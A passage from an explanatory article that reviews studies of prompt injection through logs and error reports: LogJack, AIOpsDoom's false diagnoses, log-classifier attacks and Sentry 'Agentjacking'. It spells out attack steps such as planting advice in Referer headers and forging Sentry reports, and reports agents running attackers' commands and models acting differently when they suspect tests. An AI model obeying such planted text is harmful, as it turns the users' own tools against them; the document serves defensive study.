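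The passive prompt had a much larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the planted command in 1.9% of trials instead of 53.8%, and Qwen3 Coder Next in 0.6% instead of 33.1%. Opus 4.6 fell to 0.6%, and four other models never ran it. Llama still ran it in 30.0% of trials. With most of these models, an engineer who only wants an explanation can therefore avoid most of these attacks by saying so. But the agent might still recommend the attacker's command as the fix, and Shah did not measure how often that happened.

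### Obeying an attacker and obeying any log

An agent that runs a command from a log may have been deceived by an attack, or it may run any command it reads. Shah included the ten benign items to distinguish these cases. They contained realistic faults with nothing planted, and some were reports of resolved incidents that included the commands used. At the bookshop, such a report might record that an engineer changed the payment server's permissions last week. An assistant that repeated the change after reading the report would be dangerous even without an attacker.

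Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands that repeated old repairs in 22 of 50 benign trials, so attackers may not have caused all of the dangerous commands behind its 99.4% rate on the attack items. When the owner's instruction was the passive prompt, Llama ran no dangerous commands on the benign logs but still ran the attacker's planted command in 30.0% of attack trials.

For most of the other models, the results on benign logs barely change the interpretation of the attack results. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a dangerous command in 88.1% of attack trials and 2% of benign ones, and GPT-4o did so in 62.5% and 2%. Opus 4.6 is the exception, because it ran dangerous commands slightly more often on benign logs (18%) than on attack logs (15.6%). It ran the attacker's exact command in 14 trials, but a general readiness to run commands it finds in logs might explain some of those.

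A model can notice an attack and still do something risky. Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 71.9% of attack trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4%. Shah reports that the model wrote these commands itself to investigate or repair the fault, and attributes them to the influence of the planted text. This explanation fits the benign logs, where the model ran no dangerous commands. But those logs described different faults, and some of the faults in the attack logs may have called for a risky repair even without the planted text. Shah would have needed to run the same attack logs with only the planted text removed to separate the two explanations.

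Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one item as suspicious and removed the outside address the command would have sent data to. In the same response, it then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system.

Shah identified dangerous commands by matching them against unvalidated text patterns, so a few harmless commands may count as dangerous and some harmful ones may be missed. Each trial also ended at the first dangerous command, so a model that ran a risky command of its own first does not count as having obeyed the attacker, even if it would have run the attacker's command next.

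A real assistant may also differ from Shah's agent in two ways that matter more. The agent's tools accepted any command, and Shah notes that the results are an upper bound on the harm for agents with narrower tools. The planted text was also sometimes unusually well placed. In the disguised item about missing permissions, the attacker's advice continues the application's own error message, and nothing marks it as a visitor's words. An application might copy input like this, but the student's sentence sits in the User-Agent field. Writing to a build log or an incident report may also require more access than sending a web request.

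### Filters that missed the planted text

Shah also passed every tool result through guardrails, separate filters that scan text for attacks. These recorded what they found but blocked nothing, so they didn't change what the models read. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 attack items, the one that most conspicuously announced an override. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and wrongly flagged one benign item. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool results, so it has no score.

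According to Shah, the filters detected the same planted text when they received it without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the difference to the filters' training on crude attacks, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and to timestamps and service names that make the text look routine. A filter might also miss a short attack because the rest of a long log is harmless. Shah did not vary the format and the amount of surrounding text separately, and gives no detection counts for the planted text alone. Google told Shah that bypasses of this kind were outside the scope of its reward program.

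### Attacks that describe themselves as harmless

Security analysts also use models to read logs for signs of a break-in, as in the SpiderLabs demonstrations. Suppose somebody tries to break into the bookshop's database by typing database commands into the search form. The shop's server logs the request, and if the attacker adds a sentence to it saying that the traffic is authorized, the log will contain that false claim alongside the evidence of the attack.

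Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They generated 200 log entries for each of three tasks: labelling an entry, summarizing it and recommending a response. Of each 200, 120 recorded an attack, such as password guessing or a search for private files, and the researchers planted text in one field that such an attacker could fill. They left the other 80 unchanged. The model had no tools, so an attacker could gain only a wrong judgment.

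They tried four kinds of planted text:

- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
- a false claim that a security administrator had approved the traffic
- a forged end to the log record, followed by a verdict that looked like the output of an earlier analysis
- an order with a prefix that made it look like encoded text

The study tested each kind of text against four levels of defence, which gives 48 conditions over the three tasks. At the lowest level, the model received the fields as plain text. At the next level, each field was enclosed in tags and the model was told that the contents were untrusted data. One of the two remaining levels added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The other kept the tags and limited the model's answers to fixed forms, such as three permitted labels or three prewritten recommendations.

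Direct orders never made the model label an attack as harmless, and affected at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Orders with a prefix that made them look encoded never worked, but the text after the prefix was still in plain English, so this is weak evidence about properly encoded orders.

The table shows how often the two stronger attacks succeeded. "Authority" is the false claim of approval, and "structure" is the forged end of the record.

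| Defence | Labels: authority | Labels: structure | Summaries: authority | Summaries: structure | Advice: authority | Advice: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% | 34% | 39% |
| Tags and a warning | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% | 11% | 37% |
| Tags and a phrase filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% | 21% | 8% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% | 20% | 10% |

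With 120 malicious entries in each condition, differences of less than about seven to nine points may be chance.

The average success rate across all tasks and attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But half of the attacks rarely worked even without a defence, so an attacker would not choose them. With fixed answers, the better attack on each task still succeeded 33% of the time for labels, 38% for summaries and 20% for advice.

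Adding another defence did not always help. False claims of authority hid 15% of attacks from a model with tags and a warning, but 33% when its answers were also limited to fixed labels. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model had already accepted the false claim before choosing a label, and that the limited choice pushed it toward "benign". However, the permitted labels also included "suspicious", so the model had a cautious option.

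### Why summaries fared worst

A model that labels a log entry gives a single verdict, and an obvious break-in attempt weighs heavily in it. A model that summarizes the entry also decides what to mention, what to leave out and how strongly to word it, and a forged ending can influence all of these decisions. In one case, a model described an entry as routine traffic even though it contained an unmistakable attack on a database, followed by the planted text.

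The results partly support this explanation. With tags and a warning, forged structure spoiled 75% of summaries. When the model also had to use a fixed form for its summary, the rate fell to 38%, which suggests that letting the model word its summary freely was part of the problem. When a filter removed suspicious phrases instead, the rate fell to 27%, so the forged text itself also mattered.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A label counted as a failure only if it was "benign", but a summary failed if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended with a false verdict. Without defenses, 96% of the summaries failed, though by the researchers' count none contained an explicit "benign" label. They conclude that a program that checks summaries only for that label would miss nearly every successful attack. But the example they print says the entry had been classified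 as benign, so their count may have missed some explicit verdicts.

They also did not test the malicious entries without any planted text, which would show how often the model leaves out attacks without being told to. The orders that looked encoded are a rough substitute. None of these orders spoiled a summary, so the model could usually describe these attacks correctly when it ignored the planted text.

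Like Shah's items, these logs are synthetic, and the researchers wrote the planted text themselves. The model also read one entry at a time, whereas the bookshop's assistant might summarize ten thousand. A false verdict on one of those entries might have little effect, or the summary might omit the entry, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely. The researchers included harmless entries to catch defences that flag everything as an attack, but they don't report how often the defences flagged those entries by mistake, so the drawbacks of the defences are also unclear.

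Both studies found that direct orders worked poorly and plausible text worked well. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier. With the real model, they hid none. An assistant's refusal to obey a demand to ignore its instructions therefore shows little about how it would treat a false maintenance note.

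### How well current models resist injection

Developers have released several generations of models since these tests, and the better ones now resist most planted instructions. But the measured rate depends heavily on where the model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.6 ran planted commands in 8.8% of the LogJack trials. VentureBeat, citing the system card (the developer's published account of its tests), reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

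Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the model's results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among models from other companies, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%.

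Fifteen attempts on Opus 5 were therefore about ten times as likely to produce at least one success as a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, the increase would have been fifteenfold.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that benchmark came from the security firm Gray Swan, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a browser in Anthropic's own software. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

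The security company PromptArmor measured higher rates in its *FrontierBreach* test. It added attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. Attackers succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5. At the other end of the ranking, they succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 72.9% against Beam 1.0, an open-weight model. The margins of error are two to seven points, so many models ranked next to each other may be equally resistant. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Even so, a company that picks a model without checking its resistance could end up with one much easier to steer than the best.

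None of these figures measures how often models obey instructions in logs or error messages. Anthropic's September card divides its tests into coding, computer use and browser use. A coding agent reads a lot of error text, but a single coding score also covers source files, comments and everything else the agent reads. *VATS* did test planted errors on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in only one scenario. Opus 5 would probably obey fewer of Shah's planted commands than Opus 4.6 did, since it resists other injections better, but we can't estimate how many fewer from the published scores.

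### Why a low score can mislead

LogJack and *Poisoning the Watchtower* used fixed sets of planted text, but an attacker who keeps rewriting the text can succeed more often. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text, for around 250 tries, succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose these tasks as hard cases because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected model.

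A large number of attacks does not solve this problem if most of them use the same trick. In the same experiment, two automated tools attacked one model, and one found 7,132 successful attacks while the other found 4,282. After training, the model trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The researchers think this happened partly because the tools kept rewording a few techniques. Any large set of test attacks could be similarly repetitive, including one that a developer uses to evaluate a model.

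The owner of a website that sends false errors can watch what the agent requests next and adjust the error text. An outsider who writes in the bookshop's log has a harder time refining an attack, because the assistant's answer goes only to the engineer.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The finding covers Anthropic's evaluations in general, so it does not show that suspicion lowered any injection score. But a command planted in a staged log is a fairly obvious sign of a test, and a model that noticed it might be more careful than in ordinary work.

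Most of these scores measure whether a model follows an instruction, but planted text can mislead a model without containing one. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes attacks in which researchers forged the structure of the data around a task. In one, a stranger's comment on a code-sharing site included a false author line naming one of the project's maintainers. When the user asked Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to apply the maintainer's fix, the agent proposed the stranger's command and ran it if the user approved.

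Even incorrect punctuation, such as a curly quotation mark or a dollar sign, could pass for the symbol that ends a field. The researchers used comments and web pages, not logs. If the attack also works in logs, an outsider could use a User-Agent to make a visitor's request look like a record from the bookshop's own payment system. The assistant would then report the false record to the engineer while doing exactly what she asked.

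## Misleading a model with a false diagnosis

A false record can also lead an assistant to make a harmful repair. Suppose an outsider wants the bookshop to install an old, insecure version of its database. The outsider may only need to cause errors on the shop's website and leave a sentence in the log that blames them on the current version, without telling the assistant to install the old one.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this method on AIOps ("AI for IT operations") agents, which look for the cause of a fault in a company's systems and then either recommend a repair or apply it. Three of the six authors had earlier built Mantis. The researchers automated their attack in a program called AIOpsDoom, which needs no inside knowledge of the target. The target must have a public interface, an agent that reads its telemetry, and at least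 one record that includes something from a visitor's request.

### From an error to a repair

The paper illustrates the attack with an online shop and its database:

1. The attacker scans the shop's public interface to learn which services it runs, and a crawler records which pages and forms accept input.
2. The attacker writes a false explanation for errors that have not happened yet, with a remedy. Here the remedy is to downgrade the database to MySQL 5.5, an old version with a publicly documented flaw.
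3. The attacker requests a product that doesn't exist and puts the recommendation in the Referer header. The shop logs the failure and copies the header into the log.
4. The attacker requests a hundred missing pages. The shop's monitoring system raises an alert about the errors, and the alert starts the agent.
5. The agent searches the telemetry for a cause, reads the recommendation and proposes the downgrade as the fix for a compatibility problem.
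6. If an engineer or another agent installs the old version, the attacker can use its flaw to break in.

An attacker can reliably deliver text by causing errors, because records of failures often repeat the input the system received. The attacker can't see which fields the shop logs, so AIOpsDoom tries many. It puts the text in headers, cookies and form fields, adds extra fields, and requests missing pages whose addresses contain the text. It also shuffles the requests, since agents often read only the latest part of a log. In one run against a demonstration social network, 120 requests left 29 records that contained the attacker's text.

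The attacker benefits from setting off an alarm because the alarm calls the agent. The errors also make the false diagnosis more convincing. In one example, an agent's written reasoning shows that it found nothing wrong in the network and memory readings, so it turned to the web server's log. After reading the planted explanation there, it wrote that it had found the root cause and that this fitted the alert. It then moved to submit its report. The match between the alert and the explanation was not evidence for the diagnosis, because the attacker had produced both.

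A language model can write the false diagnoses too. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the results of a scan, the alert they expected to cause and the remedy they wanted. In their example, the attacker wants the target to open a certain network port. GPT-4.1 wrote ten explanations for the failing logins. They attributed the failures to services ranging from email to the database, and all ended by recommending opening that port.

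### What "adversarial reward-hacking" means

Pasquini and colleagues use the term "adversarial reward-hacking" for planted text that gives a plausible but wrong explanation of an error, leading an agent to choose a harmful action as the solution to its own task. The text has a "lead", which gives the supposed cause, and a "body", which gives the remedy. AIOpsDoom adds a random label that presents the text as a solution or as a hint from a person.

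The name comes from reward hacking, a problem in training. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for good behavior, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in how the reward is determined. The model may behave in a way that scores well but isn't what the developers wanted, or it may interfere with the scoring itself. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) still uses this distinction to classify how research agents cheat. In an interview for The CyberWire, *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot can tip the dust back onto the floor and collect it again.

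The robot finds its own loophole and raises its score without cleaning the house, whereas an attacker gives the operations agent its shortcut, and the agent gets no reward for taking it. The attack doesn't retrain the model or exploit a score. The two cases are alike only in that an easy answer replaces the real work. The researchers attribute the agent's mistake to "eagerness" to solve the task, but they did not test this against the simpler possibility that the model treats whatever it reads in a log as true. The term "false diagnosis" describes the method without assuming either explanation.

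### How often the agents accepted it

The researchers tested two agents on three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and can draw on past failures. Both agents ran on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted one of three repairs: installing software from the attacker's own source, downgrading a service, or switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair five times.

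The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials, or 90%.

| Condition | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Social network | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Online shop | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Hotel booking site | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| ReAct agent | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Flash agent | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| Downgrade | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Attacker's software source | 53 of 60 (88%) |
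| Unencrypted health checks | 53 of 60 (88%) |

The hotel site was the hardest target because outsiders could write only in its records of requested addresses, where encoding garbled the text and the agents often ignored it. On the online shop, most attack failures happened because the planted text never reached the model. AIOpsDoom produced only about five or six tainted records per 100 requests there, compared with about 75 on the social network. The attack still worked in 92% of the shop trials, so logging little of what visitors write gave the shop hardly any protection.

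The alert in these trials went off after more than 100 errors in a minute. With an alert for failed logins, the attack succeeded in all ten trials, which used Flash with GPT-4.1 on the social network. When the same agent ran on a schedule with no alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials across the three applications.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final report matched the attacker's remedy, so the 90% rate measures bad recommendations, not break-ins. The MySQL downgrade is an illustration, and the tested downgrades involved web servers and other network software. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether the reports matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Some reports were also less definite than "success" suggests. One of the printed examples recommends either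 switching to unencrypted health checks or repairing the server's encryption, and the repair would have been harmless.

The 180 trials used only nine different diagnoses, one for each application and remedy, and both models are now well out of date. The applications also had no real fault. The errors came from requests for pages that did not exist, so there were few plausible alternatives to the planted explanation. In a separate test with real faults and no attacker, Flash with GPT-4.1 failed all nine runs of the tasks in which it had to analyze the cause. An agent that rarely finds the right explanation by itself may be especially likely to accept an explanation it finds in the log.

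The researchers then replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions or to play a character without ethics. Each ended with an order to install the attacker's software. They tested these injections on the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o, a combination in which the false diagnoses had worked in all 15 trials. None of the standard injections worked. The agent recognized an attack in 53.6% of the runs and ignored the text in 42.9%.

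The successful texts also contained orders, telling the reader to downgrade a server or add a software source, so the results don't show that models follow evidence but ignore orders. Unlike the failed texts, they gave a reason that fitted the alert and left out the suspicious openings. A fairer test of whether the false cause matters would have used the same order with and without it. LogJack's disguised remedies also worked better than blunt commands on some models, but they leave the same question open.

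### When a person approves the fix

In many companies, an engineer decides whether to apply an agent's repair, so Pasquini and colleagues designed their remedies to look like ordinary ones. No engineers took part in the study, so the 90% is the rate at which a bad recommendation would have reached an engineer. Nobody knows how many of those recommendations engineers would have approved.

The researchers argue that many would, because the agents added true details to the false diagnosis. In one case, the planted text blamed the web server in general terms, and the agent's report gave the server's exact version number. Such details make a report look like the result of an investigation. The researchers say the public can't get these details, but one of their planted texts for the failed-login test contains the same version number, so an outsider could apparently find it.

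In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about police examiners who use language models to search seized devices. They point to automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. Because of this bias, an attacker only has to make the model produce something the examiner will accept, rather than deceive the examiner completely. They did not test this on people either.

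An engineer who looked closely could have caught some of these diagnoses. On the social network, the planted text recommended a "downgrade" to version 1.25.3 of the web server nginx. The site was running OpenResty 1.15.8.1, which is built on nginx and bases its version numbers on nginx's. The supposed downgrade would have installed a newer version, as anyone who compared the two numbers could have seen, yet the agents recommended it in all 20 main trials.

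The original log entry showed the advice where a username should be, which would look absurd to anyone who knew the format, but the agent reported the same advice as its own finding. In an interview with The CyberWire, Pasquini sensibly recommends that a person confirm any high-stakes operation, but an engineer who receives only the report has no way of knowing that a stranger wrote the diagnosis.

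### Injection, poisoning or deception

Pasquini describes the attack in the same interview as "a tailored form of indirect prompt injection". Others would call it data poisoning, or simply a lie. Three entries in the bookshop's log show where these descriptions differ:

- **A command.** A visitor's User-Agent tells the assistant to install an old version of the database.
- **A false recommendation.** A visitor's User-Agent claims that the current database is causing the errors and that the old version cures them.
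- **A true error, caused selectively.** A visitor sends a hundred broken requests to the shop's new checkout page and none to any other page. The server records each failure accurately. The visitor hopes that the assistant will blame the new page and bring back the previous one, which has a known flaw.

"Data poisoning" doesn't describe any of the three entries well. The term usually means corrupting a model's training data so that the model changes. These entries don't change the model, and if the engineer deletes them, the next investigation is unaffected. The term would fit better if the shop later trained a model on its old logs and incident reports. Some researchers also use "poisoning" for corrupting telemetry that a finished system reads, but this broader sense covers all three entries and so doesn't help to tell them apart.

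Breitinger and colleagues distinguish between falsifying evidence and giving an instruction to whoever reads it. False evidence can mislead any reader, including a person, while only a model will carry out an order it finds in the evidence. On this view, the command is an injection and the false recommendation is doctored evidence. But the same attack can be worded either way. "Install the old version" is an order and "the old version doesn't have this fault" is a claim, and both could lead to the same downgrade.

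Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, instead count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In their example, a company asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer claims in the evidence that the correct refund is $1,074.99. That claim is an injection even if it contains no instruction, because the buyer doesn't set the refund. If the company had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer would be ordinary misinformation, since the buyer is the proper source for that.

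The authority test suits the bookshop's log better. A visitor can tell the shop which browser she uses, and a lie about that only puts a false entry in the log, but she has no say in which database the shop should run. The false recommendation is therefore prompt injection because of its source and purpose, and its content also makes it deception.

The selectively caused error is harder to classify. Under a broad reading of the authority test, it would count as prompt injection, because the visitor wants to influence a decision about the checkout page but has no authority over it. However, the visitor planted no misleading text. The server accurately reported real events, and the visitor only chose which ones would happen. It seems better to call this deception, because if it counts as prompt injection, so does every staged fault, and engineers can no longer tell from the term whether there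 is any text to remove.

| Log entry | Misleading words from the visitor | False claim | Order | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Prompt injection |
| False recommendation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Prompt injection and deception |
| Selectively caused error | No | No | No | Deception |

AIOpsDoom combines the last two by causing real errors and then supplying a false explanation for them. The trials with standard injections give a rough idea of what the errors do alone, since the log contained just as many errors but the agent had no usable false diagnosis. The agent never proposed the attacker's remedy, and in one published report it recommended limits on suspicious visitors. Real errors alone therefore gave the attacker little control over the choice of repair. An attacker who would accept any disruptive repair, such as a restart, needs less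 control, but the researchers did not count how often the agent proposed one.

### Filters that look for instructions

Pasquini and colleagues tested three prompt-injection detectors on their false diagnoses, checking each line of the system's output separately. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every one. DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but this means little for PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 because they flagged nothing.

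DataSentinel, as Breitinger and colleagues describe it, gives a model an instruction along with the suspect text and raises an alarm if the text makes the model abandon that instruction. A false claim doesn't give the model another task, which helps explain DataSentinel's result. Pasquini and colleagues partly attribute the other two detectors' results to training on ordinary prose instead of logs, much as Shah does for the filters that failed on LogJack. They did not test this explanation separately either.

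Detectors also struggle with ordinary injections in unfamiliar material. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested published detectors on the output of agents' tools. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they missed almost every injected output. But one of them, PIGuard, caught nearly every injection at the same false-alarm rate on a different benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they varied only what the planted text was meant to change and kept its location, the task and the harmful result the same. Some texts stated a new objective, such as issuing the larger refund. Others made a false claim about the current situation or the meaning of a figure the agent had read. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of new objectives to 2.4% across five models, but false claims about the situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time and false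 interpretations of a figure 9.5%.

Claims about the situation also worked better than objectives when there was no defence, so part of the first gap probably has nothing to do with detection. False interpretations did not work better than objectives without a defence, yet about four times as many of them got through when the defence was used. That is good evidence that this defence misses some attacks because they don't look like instructions. Overall success rates are low, averaging 17.0% for undefended agents, perhaps because each user's request identified the source that should settle the matter. An engineer who asks why a website is failing usually can't identify such a source.

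A filter that looks for instructions could therefore stop the command in the bookshop's log but miss the false recommendation, especially if the visitor phrases it as a statement. A defence based on where the words came from could handle both in the same way. AIOpsShield, from the same researchers as AIOpsDoom, replaces visitors' words with neutral labels before the agent reads the log. Neither approach would catch the errors that a visitor causes selectively. To avoid being misled by those, the assistant has to test its diagnosis against something the visitor can't influence, for example by placing its own order through the new checkout page.

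False claims do not always work, even when nothing filters them out. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers added comments to program code stating that it had already passed a security audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models that reviewed the code. Those models could judge the code directly, whereas an operations agent often has only the log.

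## What an attacker gains, and whose flaw it is

The fourth condition is that steering the agent causes harm that benefits the attacker. An operations agent that accepts a stranger's diagnosis has so far only written a report. Whether the condition is met depends on what the agent can do next and on what people and other programs do with the report.

### From a wrong summary to running code

The possible effects range from a false sentence on an engineer's screen to an attacker's program on her computer. The table lists them by the permissions the model needs.

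| Effect | What the model must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summary | Answer a question | SpiderLabs' chatbots reported a false address for the attacker |
| Hidden alert | Label, rank or close alerts | GPT-4o mini labelled attacks as benign in Pandey and Bhujang's tests |
| Leaked data | Read private data and send something out | An agent gave Kosman's calculator a private key |
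| Changed system | Alter settings, permissions or software | Models in LogJack tried to widen a program's permissions |
| Executed code | Run commands or install packages | Models in LogJack tried to run an attacker's program |

Gaining more permissions doesn't always let an attacker do more damage. Running a program in a sealed test machine may achieve nothing, while hiding one alert can give a thief an extra week in the bookshop's customer database.

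An attacker can do harm through an assistant that can only answer questions, because the engineer who reads its answers has the permissions it lacks and can act on them. Suppose somebody spends a night guessing passwords for the shop owner's account, and types usernames that describe the traffic as a scheduled test. In the morning, the engineer asks the assistant whether anything unusual happened. If it repeats the claim as its own finding, she does nothing and the attacker can keep guessing the next night. If the planted text names the wrong computer as the source, as in SpiderLabs' demonstrations, she might disconnect the payroll department.

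A summary can also become another program's input. Sentry, a widely used service that collects error reports from companies' software, has an AI agent called Seer that reads those reports. SecurityWeek describes an attack in which Seer reads a false report and only has to pass the fake fix in it to a coding agent as its own suggestion. The coding agent trusts Seer and runs the attacker's code.

That attack was one of several that the startup Tenet Security presented in August 2026 under the name Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet's researchers demonstrated them at the DEF CON hacking conference on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes a company's own agents changing a live system by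 rerouting its email and web traffic around its firewall. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* points out that a firewall can correctly block an attacker's request and still record the text for an agent to read. OpenClaw made the same kind of record when it logged the clients it had refused.

### Agentjacking

Two months earlier, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described a simpler attack on Sentry's users and called the method Agentjacking.

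When code on a website that uses Sentry fails in a visitor's browser, the browser can send Sentry a report. The browser needs a key called a Data Source Name (DSN) to do this, so the page has to include the key, and any visitor can copy it. Sentry documents this as safe because the key lets people send reports but not read them.

If the bookshop used Sentry, the attack would go like this:

1. The attacker copies the key from the shop's website.
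2. The attacker sends Sentry a report of a crash that never happened, with no password. The attacker can fill in the error message, the stack trace, the details of the supposed user and several other fields.
3. The report uses Markdown to imitate the layout of Sentry's own guidance. It includes a "Resolution" section with a command to run.
4. A developer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server.
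5. The agent runs the command, which downloads a package from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and runs it with the developer's permissions.

The OpenClaw and AIOpsDoom attacks needed real failures and depended on the victim's software to copy the planted words into a record. In the Sentry attack, the attacker writes the whole record. Sentry can't easily reject it, because strangers' browsers use the same key to send genuine reports. The attacker can also choose some of the field names, according to The Hacker News (2026), so a model can't rely on those names to separate Sentry's words from the sender's.

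Tenet used its own package, which collected limited information. Heal Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that the package looked for environment variables (settings that often include passwords), measured the size of configuration files and inspected network connections. It sent the findings to Tenet with a label identifying it as a security scan. An attacker's package could have sent the passwords and cloud keys themselves. Tenet demonstrated that outsiders could run code on developers' machines, and inferred from what the package found that they could also steal secrets.

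### What Tenet's figures count

News reports usually give three of Tenet's figures together, though each measures something different: 2,388 organizations exposed, more than 100 agents hijacked, and an 85% success rate.

For each of the 2,388 organizations, Tenet found a valid key that would let an outsider send false reports. Its researchers inspected websites' code and searched public indexes, according to Heal Security, and only 71 of the organizations were in Tranco's list of the million most popular websites. Since Sentry intends these keys to be public, a longer search would probably have found more. The count covers only the first condition and doesn't show how many of the organizations had connected an agent to Sentry or given that agent a command line.

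The second figure is closer to a count of successful attacks, but the sources count different things. Tenet's post counts more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* counts organizations whose assistants ran the package, and The Hacker News counts organizations that Tenet tested. These counts could be quite different, because dozens of developers at one company may each use an agent. Tenet calls the tests controlled but also reports that its code ran at real organizations, from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. The press accounts don't mention whether those organizations had agreed to take part.

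If Tenet sent false reports to all 2,388 organizations, and agents at 100 of them ran the package, the attack worked at about 4% of them. If it sent fewer, the share was higher. The other agents did not necessarily resist the attack, since at many organizations nobody may have asked an agent to read the report.

The 85% must therefore be a share of something else, probably of cases in which an agent had already fetched the planted report. The Hacker News gives it as the success rate "against injected errors" across several popular coding assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among them, while Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives the figure for Claude Code alone. None of these accounts gives the number of trials. If the attack succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from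 about 62% to 97%. With 850 successes in 1,000 independent trials, the range would be only a few points wide.

Multiplying 2,388 by 85% is not a sound way to estimate how many organizations would fall to the attack. The result, about 2,000, assumes that all 2,388 organizations have an agent that reads Sentry's reports and can run commands.

The success rate is surprisingly high compared with some earlier results. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom ran the planted command in LogJack, and Codex followed none of the false errors from VATS. Differences between the attacks might explain the gap. Many of Shah's commands were obviously risky, such as one that widened a program's permissions, whereas running a diagnostic package is ordinary work for a coding agent. Tenet's text also imitated Sentry's guidance, and the developer had asked for a fix. It's hard to say how much each difference mattered without knowing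 the exact models and settings.

Tenet may also have revised its text until it worked. It did so for at least one of the August attacks, in which it used one AI session to devise an attack on another. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that each refusal "revealed the wording it would accept". An outsider who can't see how the victim's assistant replies could still practise on a private copy of the same product.

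Tenet has a commercial interest in all three figures. It specializes in securing autonomous agents, and its post concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is in the agent as it runs. The figures may still be right, but no outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

### Evidence of criminal use

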